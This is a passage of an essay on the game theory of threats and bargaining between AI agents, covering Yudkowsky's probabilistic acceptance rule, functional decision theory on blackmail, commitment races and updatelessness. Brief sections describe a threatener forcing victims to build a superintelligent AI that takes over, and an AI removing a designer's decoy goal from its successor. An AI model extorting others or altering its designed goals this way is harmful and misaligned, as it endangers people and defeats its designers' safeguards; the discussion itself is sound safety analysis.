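An inverter may be hard to recognize before it makes a threat, since traders also study what other agents want, and agents that only mean to retaliate make similar preparations. A society that destroyed suspected inverters would probably destroy some honest agents too, and an agent that expected suspicion might attack first. Waiting for a threat before acting would avoid many of these mistakes, but by then the inverter might be ready to carry out the threat.

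Everyone is safer once an inverter is gone, so each agent would like someone else to remove it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, in which the most vulnerable have the strongest reason to contribute. An inverter could exploit this by choosing a victim with unusual values, because other agents may not care about the outcome it threatens.

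Yudkowsky's rule has an advantage here because it condemns inversion whoever the victim is. Similarly, according to the essay, disapproval of extortion in general can protect agents whose values few others share. Agents could also merge their values, which would give them a direct reason to help one another. According to LessWrong's page on *values handshakes*, its name for such mergers, the agents could then present a united front to anyone who threatened them. However, Miller and colleagues' paperclip AI lost everything it originally wanted after agreeing to a merger of this kind.

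### How far a threat can move its victim

One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that raw power, including intelligence, will always matter more than the upper hand in negotiation. If a threatener can lower the victim's utility by at most X, the victim will never give up more than X to prevent it, however skilled the threatener is. If X is large because the threatener is very strong, it can probably get what it wants without the victim's help. The commenter concluded that blackmail matters only between agents of similar strength, or where destroying is much easier than creating, and thought both situations unlikely.

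The bound holds for any victim that only compares the consequences of giving in and refusing. Parfit gives the example of a man with a bomb on a desert island, who forces another to work for him by threatening to kill them both. The bomber must leave his victim's life worth living, because otherwise the victim would lose nothing by letting the bomb go off.

But X depends on both the threatener's strength and what the victim dreads, and an inverter tries to make X as large as possible. If the man on the island could threaten something worse than death, his victim might keep obeying even when life was no longer worth living. A weak agent that understands its victim well may therefore have more leverage than a strong one that doesn't.

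The claim that destroying is rarely much easier than creating also seems doubtful. Anyone with a match can burn down a warehouse that took a year to build. A superintelligent AI would guard its warehouses better than people do, so the commenter's argument is more convincing where one AI is far stronger than everyone else. Someone replied that bargaining might matter little on Earth in that case, but did not think this removed the problem of commitment races in general.

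Threats can also help an agent gain power. Another commenter pointed out that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive to work and can't make them too miserable, or they will rebel. A threatener could avoid these limits by making its victims build a superintelligent AI that serves the threatener, and letting that AI take over. It would need only this one concession to become powerful as well as good at making threats.

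### Separation from hyperexistential risk

If an inverter's leverage depends on what its victim dreads, an AI's designers can reduce that leverage by choosing the AI's goals carefully. Yudkowsky makes a similar proposal in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a note on AI safety. He defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an outcome even worse than everyone dying. He argues that designers should keep an AI's design far from any that could produce such an outcome, so that no small change would turn one into the other.

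An AI built to pursue everything people value would violate this principle. Its goals would have to include an exact account of what people find good and bad, and reversing a single sign would make it pursue the worst outcome on that scale. A sign error in a paperclip AI would only make it avoid paperclips. If the AI were the kind that gives in to threats, an extortionist could also use its account of human values to choose what to threaten. Kokotajlo similarly worries that if an AI with our values fought agents with other values, we would wish we had built a paperclip maximizer instead.

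Yudkowsky considers giving the AI a decoy, an idea close to surrogate goals. The designers would make the AI regard some harmless event, such as a particular string of characters appearing on paper, as the worst thing possible. If its goals were then reversed, it would fill the universe with useless paper, and extortionists would also threaten it with paper. But he expects this simple version to fail, because the AI would notice that nobody had any reason to produce the paper except that its goals forbade it. It could then remove the danger by leaving the decoy out of its successor's goals.

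He prefers to give early AIs limited tasks and no complete description of human values, especially of the outcomes people consider worse than death. Such an AI would avoid any side effects its operators had not approved, so it would not need a list of the worst ones. This would protect against sign errors and give extortionists less to use against the AI, but they could still threaten its operators. It may also be hard to keep an AI ignorant of what people dread, because language models learn a good deal about it from human writing. Designers may have more control over whether an AI's goals refer to those outcomes than over whether it knows about them.

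## Refusing unfair demands without wrecking the bargain

Most greedy demands don't come from inverters. A proposer who offers $4 out of $10 may be trying his luck, or he may sincerely believe he deserves $6. A responder who always takes the $4 gives every proposer a reason to offer $4 or less, but one who always refuses loses $4 each time, even when the proposer meant no harm. Yudkowsky recommends that the responder usually accept the $4, but refuse just often enough that the proposer would do better on average by offering $5.

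### How the rule developed

Yudkowsky took the first step in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, a 2013 online post. Two agents that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Over four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one agent insists on defecting once while the other cooperates in all four rounds, which would give the first agent 14 and the second 9. Yudkowsky thinks the second should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because an agent whose code showed that it would accept this deal would never be offered a better one.

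A flat refusal is wasteful if the agents honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, while the other agent thinks it should get 13 and you should get 11. Accepting its proposal would reward it for having that opinion. But you could accept a deal that gave you 10 and the other agent 11. You would both get more than the 8 you would each get if you refused, and the other agent would still get less than the 12 you consider fair. Yudkowsky's principle was to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

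Often no such deal is available, but the agents can create one by leaving the result partly to chance. A commenter suggested accepting the proposal of 11 and 13 with 80% probability and defecting otherwise. You then average 10.4, and the other agent averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, so it gains nothing by asking for 13.

Another commenter suggested reducing waste by giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves, which here means 11 for you and 12 for the other agent. Your share would then depend only on the other agent's opinion, so you could lower your opinion of what the other agent deserves without losing anything, and a spiteful agent would do so. Under Yudkowsky's approach, greed leaves the greedy agent at least slightly worse off. Good incentives may require some waste. According to Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, Stuart Armstrong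 had proved that no bargaining solution can avoid all waste and also give agents no reason to lie about their utility functions.

The Arbital page contains a formula for how often a responder might accept each offer. Yudkowsky later put the rule into *Planecrash*, where children learn it at school, and used it in his reply to Kokotajlo. In 2024, Mikhail Samin's post on how to give in to threats without encouraging them extended the rule to Chicken and proposed using it in all games.

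The rule still lacks a proper foundation. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) tried to formalize the 2013 idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. But the Arbital page describes the acceptance formula as an informal suggestion and says that nobody had derived a solution from scratch in any plausible system.

### The rule and three cases

A demand beats a fair deal only if the other side is likely enough to yield. Yudkowsky's rule is to keep the probability of yielding, p, just below that threshold:

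p < (f − r) / (t − r).

Here f is the demander's payoff from a fair deal, t is its payoff if the demand is accepted, and r is its payoff if the demand is refused. Since all three payoffs are the demander's, the responder doesn't have to compare the demander's utility with its own, except perhaps in deciding what is fair.

In the Ultimatum game, the responder accepts a proposer's demand for $6 just under 5/6 of the time. The proposer averages just under $5 and the responder about $3.33, so they lose about $1.67 between them. One of Samin's readers suggested a simpler rule, in which the responder accepts any share with a probability equal to that share. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but the responder then accepts $4 only 40% of the time and rejects even a fair offer half the time.

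In Chicken, where the fair deal is the coin toss, a driver whose opponent has committed to going straight should swerve just under 102/105 of the time, or about 97%.

| Response to a driver who will go straight | Responder's average | Committed driver's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Always swerve** | −1 | 5 |
| **Swerve just under 97% of the time** | −3.8 | Just under 2 |
| **Never swerve** | −100 | −100 |

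Always swerving gives the best result against a driver who has already committed, but it also gives every other driver a reason to commit. Suppose everyone commits against a driver who always swerves, so that driver gets −1 each time. A driver who follows the rule gets 2 from those who agree to the coin toss and −3.8 from those who commit anyway. The rule is therefore better than always swerving as long as no more than about half of the others commit, whereas never swerving is better than always swerving only if fewer than 3% do.

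The formula also covers pure extortion, where the two sides have nothing to share, though Samin doesn't work through such a case. Suppose an extortionist demands a payment of 10. If the victim refuses, the extortionist can do 100 units of harm but loses 1 itself by doing so. The fair result is no payment and no harm, which is worth 0 to the extortionist. The victim should therefore pay less than (0 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 1/11, of the time. If the extortionist always carries out its threat after a refusal, the victim loses about 92 on average, compared with 10 if it always pays and 100 if it never does.

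This is much harsher than in Chicken because the extortionist has so little to lose. If it lost 40 by carrying out the threat, the victim could pay just under 80% of the time and would lose about 28 on average. Because it loses only 1, the rule has the victim almost never pay, so the rule must deter nearly as many demands as never paying would have to. If an agent that always paid would face the demand every time, following the rule is better only if it prevents at least 89% of those demands.

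The formula doesn't include the harm to the victim. If an inverter found a way to do 1,000 units of harm with the same loss to itself, the victim should still give in less than 1/11 of the time, even though it would lose about 910 units on average. Giving in more often would make the threat profitable.

No acceptance rate can deter someone who would gain by carrying out the threat. Refusing the raiders, for example, would only get the farmer killed. Samin agrees that a borrower should heed a bank that would repossess the house for its own benefit.

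### Why committing earlier doesn't help

In the example with Monday and Friday, an agent gained by committing early to 7 out of 10 only if the other agent gave way more than 5/7 of the time, or about 71%. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the other agent gives way slightly less often than that, so the hasty agent averages just under 5 and would have done better by waiting.

The rule depends on what the demander asks for and what it stands to gain or lose, not on when it decided or whether it can still change its mind. Yudkowsky told Kokotajlo that nobody could get around his answer to a $6 demand by committing before him, and that he expected the correct version of this reasoning to cover all such cases.

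Samin adds that an agent doesn't have to commit to the rule first. It can learn of a demand before deciding anything and still respond as it would have at any other time. He expects such agents to face few threats, because others will see that threatening them isn't worthwhile.

*A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* makes a similar point about the people who build AIs. If an AI insists on fairness no matter what, nobody gains by building a cleverer negotiator to play against it. Otherwise, developers could spend their time making each AI a little better at the Ultimatum game than its rivals.

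A narrow consequentialist would still take an offer of $4. Refusing it makes sense only as part of a policy that proposers can foresee. Yudkowsky defends this policy with what he calls logical decision theory, under which an agent should consider that others may have predicted its reasoning before they acted. The policy does not deter someone who committed to a demand before knowing about the policy.

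### An incentive rather than a punishment

The children in *Planecrash* divide 12 sweets. A child who thinks six each is fair accepts an offer of five with a probability slightly below 6/7, and an offer of four with a probability slightly below 6/8. The probability falls because a greedier demand gains more when it is accepted, so it must be accepted less often to be unprofitable. Their teachers stress that the aim is not to punish greedier children more harshly. A child who asks for seven by mistake still averages almost six.

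The responder bears nearly all of the cost, so a responder who wanted to punish the proposer would choose a different rule. Compared with an even split in the $10 game, a proposer who asks for $6 loses about a cent on average, while the responder loses $1.67.

People seem to choose a different rule from Yudkowsky's formula. The table compares the formula's acceptance rates with those from one experiment, as given on the Arbital page.

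| Offer out of $10 | Formula: accepted | Formula: proposer's average | People: accepted | People: proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$4** | 83% | $4.99 | 79% | $4.74 |
| **$3** | 71% | $4.98 | 45% | $3.15 |
| **$2** | 62% | $4.98 | 27% | $2.16 |
| **$1** | 55% | $4.97 | 20% | $1.80 |

People accepted $4 about as often as the formula recommends, but rejected lower offers much more often than it recommends. Those who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 92% of the time, which is too lenient because a proposer facing them would average $5.52 by offering $4 and only $4.95 by offering $5.

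You may have to refuse unfair offers more often to make up for other responders who accept them too readily. Suppose you accept $3 with 70% probability, which gives the proposer an average of $4.90. If others accept it with 90% probability, he averages $6.30 against them. By Arbital's calculation, if more than one responder in 14 accepts that often, and the proposer can't tell which kind he has met, he should offer $3 to everyone.

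The same applies if the proposer misjudges you. Someone who thinks you are five percentage points more likely to accept $4 than you are will expect about $5.30 from offering it. To deter him, you would have to accept less than 78% of the time, which lowers your average payoff from $3.33 to about $3.13. An agent that follows the rule therefore has to choose a safety margin. A larger margin deters more proposers who misjudge the agent, but wastes more when someone honestly disagrees about what is fair.

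In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes trying a version of the rule in his annual review. He told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, and that the probability of his staying would be 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if he was put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. We can't tell from this whether the announcement affected his rating, but it does show that the other side has to trust that the roll is honest, since his boss never saw it. He had offered to use a random number generator that the company could check, but the company didn't think this was necessary.

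A commenter objected that flatly refusing anything less than half would give the other side just as much reason to be fair. Announcing a probability of refusal might even encourage an optimist to make a low offer and hope it is accepted. The objection is right when the other side is certain to respond rationally. When that isn't certain, refusing only some of the time saves most of the deals that a flat refusal would lose.

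### Unknown payoffs and repeated offers

To apply the formula, the responder needs to know what the demander stands to gain and lose. Samin advises responders who know nothing about the demander's payoffs never to give in to a threat. Those who know a little should give in rarely enough to be sure that the demander doesn't gain by making the threat.

This caution can lead to large losses. Suppose driver B doesn't know whether A would lose 100 or only 10 in a crash. To be safe, B must assume 10 and swerve just under 80% of the time. If A goes straight anyway, B averages −20.8 instead of −3.8 because it crashes much more often.

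B can't just ask A how much it would lose in a crash, because A has a reason to exaggerate. If A would lose only 10 but B believes it would lose 100, B will swerve 97% of the time and A will average about 4.6, well above the 2 from a coin toss. People who make threats usually want to seem to have little to lose, but against this rule they would rather seem certain to go ahead despite having a lot to lose.

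The responder also has to see clearly what the other side is demanding. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a player who claims resources and a responder who sees the claim only imperfectly before deciding whether to contest it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both know each other's preferences, and the model predicts more of it when the responder sees the claim less clearly. If the game is repeated, the responder can deter aggressive claims as long as the claimant knows what the responder saw, but otherwise deterrence may be impossible.

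Another difficulty arises when the proposer can try again. Samin considers a proposer who asks for $9 and, if refused, offers an even split. If the responder accepts the first offer half the time, the proposer gets $9 half the time and $5 the other half, an average of $7. The formula still gives the right answer if we apply it carefully. After a refusal, the proposer gets the same $5 he would get from a fair deal, so r equals f and the responder should never accept the first offer. Samin therefore suggests that the responder refuse all the early offers, explain the rule, and roll dice only for the final one.

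A reader pointed out that people sometimes improve their offers for honest reasons. A buyer may leave, find that the alternatives are worse than he thought, and come back with a higher offer. A seller who refuses to reopen the talks will lose good deals, but one who always reopens them encourages buyers to start low. The reader knew of no strategy that avoids both problems.

### Honest disagreement

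In the joint project worth 100, A thinks it deserves 50 and B thinks it deserves 70, so they get nothing if neither accepts less.

Suppose instead that B proposes its own split and A follows Yudkowsky's rule. A accepts just under 5/7 of the time, so B averages almost 50 and A about 21. If A proposes an even split and B follows the rule, B thinks A deserves 30 but is asking for 50, so B accepts just under 3/5 of the time and each averages about 30. Together they lose an average of about 29 points in the first case and 40 in the second, which is much better than losing all 100.

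Each proposer could have got the same average payoff without the risk by offering what the other side considered fair. In *Planecrash*, a child who is unsure what is fair sometimes offers an extra sweet to avoid a refusal, and the other child may hand it back. This works well among friends, but in the story the children wouldn't play this way with true aliens. Offering more whenever the other side thinks it deserves a large share would reward it for thinking so.

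The rule wastes more as the two agents' ideas of fairness move apart. If A and B each thought it deserved 90 of the 100 points, the responder would accept a demand for 90 only one time in nine, and together they would lose about 89 points on average. One of Samin's readers worried that this could happen often in settings more complex than simple games, where agents have many more ways to disagree. The rule might then do almost as badly as never giving in, unless agents also adjusted their ideas of fairness.

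In the story, the children do adjust, and they refuse fewer offers as they come to agree on what is fair. But an agent that adjusts whenever a deal fails can be exploited. Suppose A lowers its idea of its own fair share by 1 point after each refusal, and B asks for 60 in every round. At first, A accepts 5/6 of the time and B averages about 50, so B gives up almost nothing while it waits. Each refusal makes A a little more willing to accept, and after ten refusals A thinks 60 for B is fair.

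Samin thinks adjusting is suitable for children playing with other children, who may be learning how much effort a task takes someone else. He would not expect an adult to do it with aliens, and certainly not in a direction that treats the two sides differently. This suggests that A has a good reason to change its mind if it discovers that B did more of the work than it had realized, but not merely because B keeps asking for 60. However, A may have trouble telling these cases apart if B is its main source of information about the work.

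### The stone marked "Threat"

Some opponents can't respond to incentives. Samin imagines a stone with "Threat" written on it, which stands for a player that always does the same thing in a game where everyone knows the payoffs. He would treat it like any other opponent, because more people will throw stones at an agent that gives in to them.

It would be absurd to apply this policy to natural features of the environment, and the Arbital page makes an exception for them. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should swerve, because refusing would not change how boulders behave. The page recommends giving in at most 55% of the time to a robot that someone designed to reject anything under $9, but there is no point in rejecting a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

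Critics replied that this gives agents a reason to disguise themselves as boulders, or as animals too simple to understand the rule. Samin answers that the right response depends on why the boulder is there. The driver should get out of the way if it would have come down whatever anyone's policy was, but it is a threat if someone rolled it because they expected drivers to swerve. Another reader made the same point about messengers. If a company sends a customer service agent who has no authority to offer a refund, the customer is still dealing with the company.

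This answers the objection when the driver knows where the boulder came from. When she doesn't, she may swerve for a disguised threat, which encourages more of them, or refuse to swerve for a boulder that fell naturally, which hurts her without deterring anyone. The second mistake does little harm in the Ultimatum game, where a responder who applies the rule to a natural "offer" of $1 loses only 44 cents on average. In the extortion example, the same mistake would raise the victim's average loss from 10 to 92. An agent facing a possible catastrophe therefore has much more reason to find out whether anyone is behind it, and its opponents have much more reason to hide their involvement.

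### Threateners too powerful to deter

Another of Samin's readers asked how the rule would apply to taxes. Suppose a citizen owes $10,000, thinks the tax is wholly unfair and knows that jailing him would cost the state $40,000. If his case stood alone, the rule would have him pay just under 80% of the time and otherwise refuse and risk jail. The reader thought this would be a mistake, because the state would crush anyone who tried it.

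The formula assumes that the demander will drop its demand if this responder makes it unprofitable. A state sets one policy for millions of people and won't change it because one citizen refuses at random. The state may also gain from jailing him if that keeps everyone else paying, and then no refusal will deter it. The reader saw a similar problem with online mobs, since a victim can't make the attackers worse off for attacking.

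Samin replied that taxes aren't obviously unfair, because people want a government that works. He also argued that if most people were smart, they would overthrow a government that made unfair demands instead of giving in. This second argument depends on the whole population refusing, rather than one citizen, because a state can't realistically jail everyone. It therefore helps only those who can refuse together. Copies of one AI system might find this easier than taxpayers, since they would tend to reach the same decision without organizing.

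## Does refusal work against an agent that has already committed?

Refusing demands can protect an agent if others foresee the refusal and ask for less. Refusal seems to do no good once the other side has committed, because the agent can then only give in or suffer the threatened harm. An agent that has resolved never to give in will refuse anyway. This raises the questions of whether that refusal is rational and whether the resolution could have deterred an opponent that committed without knowing about it.

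### Parfit's desert island

Parfit examined such a refusal in a story about two men on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb. Both are transparent, so neither can deceive the other about his character. At first, neither ever does anything he believes will be worse for himself. The man with the bomb then turns himself into a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. This lets him force the other man to work as his slave. The slave cannot escape by killing him, because the bomb will explode unless its owner regularly dials a secret number.

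The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores every threat whatever the consequences. The bomber would see the change and stop making threats, because he would have to carry them out and die. Parfit assumes that people can become threat-ignorers only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The slave therefore has an excellent reason to make himself believe this.

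He does so, and then both men have bad luck. The bomber forgets for a moment that the slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the slave has just picked. The slave knows that the bomber will do it but refuses anyway, and they both die.

Parfit concludes that it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore this threat, since refusing was disastrous for him and better for no one. He calls the slave "rationally irrational". The slave had good reason to acquire his belief, but that doesn't make it true. If a false theory of rationality implied that we should believe the Earth was flat, the Earth would still be round. Parfit says the same about the belief that we should keep promises that have become worse for us to keep.

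The slave's plan depended on an earlier oversight by the bomber, who had never threatened to ignore such a change of character. If the bomber had committed himself to making and carrying out the same threats however the slave changed, the slave would have gained nothing by changing.

### Plans and acts

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in a 1984 essay on nuclear deterrence that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. He gave up that conclusion in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he proposed that an agent should continue with a plan only if she expects to do better by continuing than she would have done if she had never adopted it.

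Suppose a farmer gets her neighbour to help with her harvest this week by promising to help with his next week. Once he has helped, she could save herself a day's work by staying at home. But even if she keeps her promise, she is better off than if she had never made it, because without it he would not have helped her. Gauthier therefore thinks it is rational to keep the promise. Carrying out a failed threat is not rational on his view, because it leaves the threatener worse off than if she had never made the threat.

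The slave seems to fail Gauthier's test too. He dies if he refuses, but he would still have had a life worth living if he had never become a threat-ignorer. The later Gauthier would then agree with Parfit about the coconut, though not about promises. But if the slave will abandon his policy whenever the bomber threatens him anyway, he isn't really a threat-ignorer, and a bomber who could see this would just repeat the threat.

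### Functional decision theory on blackmail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended refusal in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. If a blackmailer predicts your response by working through your reasoning, the same procedure produces both the prediction and the response. Under functional decision theory, you choose the output with the best overall results, including its effect on the prediction. Causal decision theory leaves out that effect because it evaluates an act only by what the act will cause, and the blackmailer has already acted by the time you choose.

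In one of their examples, a blackmailer has information that would cost each of you $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless you pay her $1,000, and she can't stop the program herself. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts it only if she predicts you will pay. Causal decision theory recommends paying. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because she leaves people alone if she predicts they will refuse.

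In the original example, she never misjudges anyone. If she sometimes does, the policy's value depends on how often. The table covers the case where she is equally likely to misjudge people who would pay and people who would refuse.

| How often she is wrong | Average loss if you always refuse | Average loss if you always pay |
|---|---|---|
| **1 time in 10,000** | $100 | About $1,000 |
| **1 time in 1,000** | $1,000 | $999 |
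| **1 time in 100** | $10,000 | $990 |

Refusing is therefore the better policy only if she is wrong less than about one time in 1,000. The larger the damage is relative to the payment, the more accurate she has to be. If the information would cost you only $10,000, she could be wrong up to one time in 11.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected to this reasoning in a 2018 essay about the theory. He imagines a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay $1, just once, and he thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may be less likely to receive such a demand, but you have already received one, and nothing you do now will change that.

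*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* replies with a similar case, in which criminals encrypt a company's data only if they expect the company to pay, and misjudge a company once in a trillion trillion times. A company that refuses to pay loses its data in that one case and avoids an attack in all the others. The essay compares this to ordinary games, where a good strategy may lose in some situations to win in the rest. It says that critics judge the refusal by what happens in the one bad case, while defenders judge the policy across all cases, and it questions whether the word "rational" can settle who is right. One reader of the essay thought both sides could be right, because they are answering different questions.

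A defender of refusal can also argue that the threat you see may not be real. If the blackmailer predicts you by running a detailed simulation, you might be the simulated version, and your refusal would then save the real you $1,000. But if you are real, refusing costs you $999,000 more than paying does. By this reasoning, you should refuse only if you are more than 99.9% sure you are in the simulation. That belief may be reasonable if you always refuse and the blackmailer is almost never wrong, since nearly all the threats you see will then be simulated. It would be a strange belief about an ordinary blackmailer, who has only a hunch about what you will do.

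The dispute also matters less for an agent that can bind itself. Schwarz describes binding as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making a decision. An AI that had bound itself to refuse would not need to find refusal rational when a threat arrived. Its designers would only have to decide whether binding it was a good idea, and Parfit and Yudkowsky could both approve if the policy would deter enough threats.

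### When the threat doesn't depend on your policy

The case for refusing blackmail rests on a connection between the agent's policy and the blackmailer's choice. *Functional Decision Theory* doesn't say exactly when two procedures count as the same, and critics have objected to this. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests that, in practice, an agent should rely on a connection only if it can find it, check that it is real and gain by acting on it. Otherwise, the agent should follow causal decision theory.

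The essay discusses a predictor that judges people only by their nationality. To adapt this to extortion, suppose criminals attack English companies but not Scottish ones, because they have heard that Scots never pay. An English company that refuses to pay will lose its data, and its policy did nothing to make the attack less likely. Refusing might discourage later attacks if the criminals heard about it, but that is an ordinary concern for reputation.

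An opponent that made its commitment long ago may be like these criminals. Under the practical version of the theory, an agent that meets the ten-line program demanding 60% of a resource should probably accept 40%, unless it can find a connection with whoever wrote the program. Likewise, Samin's reason for refusing the stone marked "Threat" holds only if the people who throw stones take his policy into account.

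### A bet on each side

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, thinks the usual case for refusal doesn't account for opponents that chose their policies under uncertainty. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he points out that a conflict that turns out to be bad for everyone may still have been a risk worth taking before the facts were known.

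Suppose A and B must divide 100 points and will get nothing if they disagree. B can ask for 50, which A would certainly accept, or bind itself to demanding 70. If B thinks there is an 80% chance that A will give way, it expects an average of 56 points from demanding 70, so it commits. It then learns that A never accepts less than 50, and both get nothing. B would have done better to ask for 50, but its choice was reasonable given what it believed.

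A's policy of refusing is also a bet that enough opponents will look at it before choosing a demand. Refusing gains A nothing against opponents that have already committed to demanding 70. Suppose the opponents that look demand 50 from an agent that refuses to take less, and 70 from one that gives way. An agent that always gives way gets 30 from everyone. A gets 50 from opponents that look and nothing from the rest, so refusing is better only if more than 60% of them look. If A thinks 80% do, it expects to get 40 on average by refusing. But when A meets B, which has already committed to 70, they lose all 100 points, even though each made the better choice given its own beliefs.

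Yudkowsky's acceptance rule makes A's bet much safer, because A still averages about 21 against an opponent that is already bound. The rule beats always giving way as long as more than 30% of opponents look first. But B also does better against the rule than against a flat refusal, since B loses almost nothing by demanding 70 instead of half. If B thinks there is even a small chance that A always gives way, it may prefer to demand 70, unless A refuses somewhat more often than the rule requires.

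In the comments on the 2023 essay, a reader suggested that an AI might lower its demands after reading another agent's code and learning that the agent would refuse an excessive demand. DiGiovanni replied that this reasoning "can just be turned on its head", because the agent making the excessive demand can equally hope that others will read its code and lower theirs. He added that an agent might expect some opponents to be committed to high demands already, which makes it risky to insist on a fair share with every opponent.

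DiGiovanni and Samin had a similar exchange in 2026, beneath a research plan on making failed negotiations less costly. Samin expected that smart agents using logical decision theories would solve the problem easily, without working out the details of bargaining, and cited his own post on threats. DiGiovanni replied that Samin had shown only why nobody should threaten an agent known to follow the rule, and that someone who expected the agent to follow a different rule might already have committed to a threat.

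Kokotajlo defends refusal on narrower grounds. Exploiting someone means profiting at their expense, he argues, so nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them, though opponents may still hurt it without profiting. DiGiovanni accepts this but considers it almost true by definition. He is asking whether refusal also protects the agent from harm, and an opponent may harm it because of a commitment that looked profitable when the opponent made it. However, he thinks only an agent with rather extreme values and little to lose would want to make such a commitment, and he expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

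### Looking before committing

B could have avoided the clash by learning A's policy before choosing its own. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why B might choose not to. Suppose each agent will bargain through a program, and A has stored its program on a server that B can inspect. B would probably look only if it meant to adapt its demand to what it found, so A has a reason to make its program demand more if B has looked.

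Suppose A's program demands 70 from a B that has looked. If B looks, it is sure to get 30. If it doesn't look and asks for 50, it gets 50 when A's demand is compatible and nothing otherwise. B therefore does better by not looking if it thinks the demands are more than 60% likely to be compatible. Instead of using a program that can detect whether B looked, A could watch the server, wait until B has inspected it, and then bind itself to a high demand.

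B could instead avoid reading A's program and back down only if the two programs clash, but this gives A a reason to demand more, as other exceptions to a commitment do. DiGiovanni argues that the ability to make conditional commitments doesn't guarantee compatible demands, because each agent may gain by limiting how much its demand depends on the other's. He doesn't conclude that a clash is inevitable or that agents should risk one.

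In DiGiovanni's account, B compares how well it expects to do by looking with how well it expects to do by committing blindly. This explanation doesn't require B to be greedy, proud or afraid of exploitation. DiGiovanni distrusts explanations that rely on such motives unless someone can say why an AI would have them.

### Punishing the other side's idea of fairness

Martín Soto raised a related objection in the discussion beneath Kokotajlo's essay. Yudkowsky's rule gives the other side an incentive to make a fair offer, but the other side could likewise give you an incentive to change what you consider fair.

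Suppose two agents are dividing $10. You think $5 each is fair, but your opponent thinks it should get $7 and you should get $3. It examines your policy before play begins, and the further your idea of fairness is from its own, the more often it refuses. If you share its idea, it will always agree to give you $3. If you insist on $5, it will agree less than 3/5 of the time, so you will average less than $3 and would do better by adopting its idea.

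Soto thinks both policies appeal to us for the same reason. Each agent tries to shape the other's incentives because it expects the other to respond to its policy. If both insist, they will often fail to agree, and Soto sees no guarantee that superintelligent agents would avoid this.

Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently capable agents would not play a game in which whoever is one step more sophisticated gets $9. He expects them to choose policies that give their opponents no reason to try to be more sophisticated. If someone tried anyway, he would refuse any offer below $9, however sophisticated they were.

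If every agent follows such a policy, none gains by trying to outsmart the others. But Soto objected that the policy itself expresses an idea of fairness, about how agents should reason rather than how they should divide the money. He asked why most superintelligent agents would share it. An agent that believed others were simulating it and adapting to what they found would want to be stubborn. By refusing, Yudkowsky would also lose whatever his opponent had offered him, and his opponent would get nothing.

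One of Soto's readers defended refusal by treating the choice of a decision theory as a strategic move. In Chicken, if driver A sometimes goes straight too, driver B has less reason to commit to going straight. Soto asked why A would risk a crash once it knew that B would go straight. A might care about fairness for its own sake, or it might have judged beforehand that its policy would influence drivers like B, which is again a bet on how others choose their policies.

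### What updatelessness leaves open

An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best beforehand, so it doesn't give in merely because a threat has arrived. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you money. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

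The same agent will refuse to pay a blackmailer if refusing looked like the best policy beforehand, but it may not have. Kokotajlo notes that if an agent already believes others are committed to threatening it when it becomes updateless, it will adopt a policy of giving in to them. Suppose A, when choosing its policy for dividing the 100 points, believes that only 40% of opponents look before making their demands. Refusing every demand for 70 would be worth 20 points on average and giving way would be worth 30, so A decides to give way. It will keep doing so even if it later discovers that nearly all its opponents look.

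Updatelessness also does nothing to restrain B. If an updateless B believed at the start that most agents give way, it will keep demanding 70 after meeting one that doesn't, because it chose its policy before it had evidence about A and follows it regardless of that evidence. Two updateless agents with different early beliefs may therefore get into a fight that two agents willing to learn would have avoided. Soto counts this kind of failure among the reasons against updatelessness. He also thinks that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complicated environments because they can get trapped by their early beliefs.

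Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making a whole set of commitments at once. When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He later said he was glad he couldn't bind himself, because he suspects every version he knew of would have led him to behave disastrously in some situations.

A commenter thought an updateless agent could avoid hasty commitments by waiting until it faced a threat, then doing whatever it would have committed to if it had considered the situation earlier with its present intelligence. Kokotajlo replied that it is hard to say what this imagined earlier self should know. If it knows that people are likely to threaten it whatever it does, it will plan to give in, but if it knows too little about the world, it may commit to something that looks stupid in retrospect. As far as he could remember, every method he had heard of for deciding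 how much it should know had failed.

Another reader argued that an updateless agent should do at least as well as one that updates, since it can adopt a policy of updating whenever that looks best. Soto agreed that this is true judged by the agent's early beliefs, but those beliefs inevitably leave out a great deal, especially about other agents. The agent can partly allow for its own ignorance, but he thinks its foresight will fall far short of what it needs to bind itself forever.

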